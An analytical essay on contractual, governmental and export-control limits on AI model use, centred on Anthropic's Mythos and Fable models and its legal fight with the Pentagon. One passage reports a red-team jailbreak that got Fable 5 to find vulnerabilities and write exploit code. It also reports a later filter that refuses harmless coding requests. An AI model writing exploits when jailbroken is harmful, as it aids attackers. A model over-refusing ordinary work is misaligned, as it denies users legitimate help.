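Such contracts come closer to meeting the four conditions than mass-market terms of service do. The developer can sue over a promise the customer clearly made, so it doesn't need a copyright. The promise binds the organization that has the model, and that organization is responsible for its staff. With a few hundred customers instead of millions, the developer can ask each one for records and look into anything odd. And a bank or software company that breaks its promise is easy to find and has assets and a reputation to lose.

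Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Many partners now use the model to write patches and check software before releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The company later extended the project to about 150 more organizations, and it has also limited later Mythos models to vetted customers (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

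In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two sets of conditions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against hacking requests, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer. For those partners, vetting and a contract replace some of the software safeguards. Having fewer safeguards makes Mythos more useful to defenders, who often have to write an attack to test a defense, but it also leaves fewer obstacles for a dishonest employee at a partner company.

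FeedBagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a news aggregator page, lists a report that unauthorized users accessed Mythos despite these controls. Anthropic's options would depend on how they got in. If a partner lent out its login, Anthropic would have a contract claim against the partner. But a stranger who stole a login would have no contract with Anthropic, which would have to rely on computer crime law and on cutting off the account.

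Limited release also leaves most people out. The launch partners were large American organizations, but regional hospitals and foreign banks also have software to defend. A security firm that competes with CrowdStrike and wasn't chosen had to use weaker tools. Nobody outside Anthropic has a right to be considered. Widening the program makes it fairer, but each new partner adds employees who could misuse the model and logins that someone could steal.

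### Weights on request

Google DeepMind restricts access to the weights of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Anyone can download the code, but scientists have to request the weights through a form, *Request to access model parameters*. Applicants must give accurate information and may use the weights only for non-commercial purposes. Google grants access "at Google's sole discretion" and aims to reply within two or three business days.

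People may use the *AlphaFold 3* weights only if they got them directly from Google, so the University of Hong Kong's page on the model tells each user to request and download a personal copy. Boston University tells its researchers that successful applicants get an emailed link to download the weights. After that, Google depends on users to follow the terms honestly. If a user passes the file to a friend, the terms don't bind the friend, and Google could not switch off the friend's copy.

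The checks are also quick. Boston University says the wait is a few hours to a few days, which is long enough to confirm that an applicant works at a university but probably too short to learn much about what they intend to do.

AlphaFold 3's restrictions seem to have more to do with business than safety. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, uses the model to develop drugs. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a repost of a *Nature* article, reports that scientists objected when DeepMind first published its results without code or weights, because others could not reproduce them. In November 2024, DeepMind released the code and began accepting requests for the weights from academics. That same month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy, under a license that lets anyone use it for any purpose, so restricting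 access to AlphaFold 3's weights could not keep the capability scarce.

### The Pentagon refuses two terms

A government that dislikes Anthropic's terms can buy another model, as a company can, but it can also punish the developer. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

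Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The bans were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or block a forbidden use, so it would probably never have learned of a breach. Even if it had, contract claims against the US government normally lead to damages rather than an order to stop the breach.

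In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for models without usage-policy limits on lawful military work and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also worried that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

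Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to the military and as indispensable to it.

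Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

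### Two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under that law. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process.

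Lin also rejected the government's reasons. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but once the department has a copy, Anthropic cannot access, alter or disable it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that a future version might be poisoned. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so their only remaining argument was that they could not trust the company.

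The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under it by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. He reasoned that even if Anthropic has no kill switch, it shapes each new version through training, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. On free speech, he held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

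Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Act lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and she read the word as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018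 the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses AI, because they answer for how the country fights and a software supplier doesn't. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael gave two examples. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president,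 Nicolás Maduro.

A commander who has to telephone a vendor in an emergency has a real problem. But Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to how it had used Claude in the operation, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. The department could also have solved the problem by buying another product, which Lin agreed it was free to do. The government went much further, with measures that Anthropic's unrebutted evidence showed could cost the company "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, far more than the contract was worth.

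Anthropic's refusal also did little to prevent the two uses. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". One supplier's ban cannot stop a customer that can buy from others. The developers would all have to insist on the same limits, and if the September ruling stands, each of them will have a strong reason not to ask for them. A surveillance ban passed by Congress would bind the department whichever model it bought.

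### The June export controls

Three months after the designation, the government restricted Anthropic's models for nearly the opposite reason, that too many people could use them. The Commerce Department issued the order on June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The order led the company to shut off both models for everyone.

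A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the order. They had gotten Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were right, the order withheld very little that attackers couldn't get from other models.

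The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, with Mythos 5 still limited to selected partners. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The arrangement resembled a negotiated contract, except that Lutnick could reimpose the controls, and so shut down Anthropic's product, if the company failed to do these things.

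### Export controls compared with contracts

The June order was an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)).

| | Negotiated contract | Export control |
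|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The customer's promise | Federal statute and regulations |
| Who can impose it | The developer, if the customer agrees | The government alone |
| Whom it binds | The parties | One company by letter, or all exporters by a general rule |
| Speed | Often months of talks, though a developer can cut off hosted access at once | Hours, in June |
| Penalty for a breach | Loss of access, damages, perhaps an injunction | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for willful violations |

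The Commerce Department can act faster than any negotiation and without the developer's consent, but its legal authority over hosted models is less certain than the legal basis of an ordinary contract. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for requiring a license for every foreign person in the world on these grounds.

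Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer probably hasn't received an export, because the user never sees the weights or the code. The government could answer that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its replies. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, with a lot of work, and the regulations don't treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

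Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks, so a model's answer might be controlled technology. This argument would support a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on all foreign access. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought the existing law did not cover it.

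Weights are an easier case, because sending the file abroad transfers the technology itself. A rule against exporting the weights of a dangerous model would have a firmer basis than the June order. It would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, who never receive the file. But it could keep foreign researchers at American labs, including some who make the models safer, from working on them.

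Harvard Law Review notes that the export regulations exempt software already widely disseminated, so any such rule would have to apply before publication. When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, eight weeks after Fable 5 came back, the department had no American company it could order to take them down everywhere.
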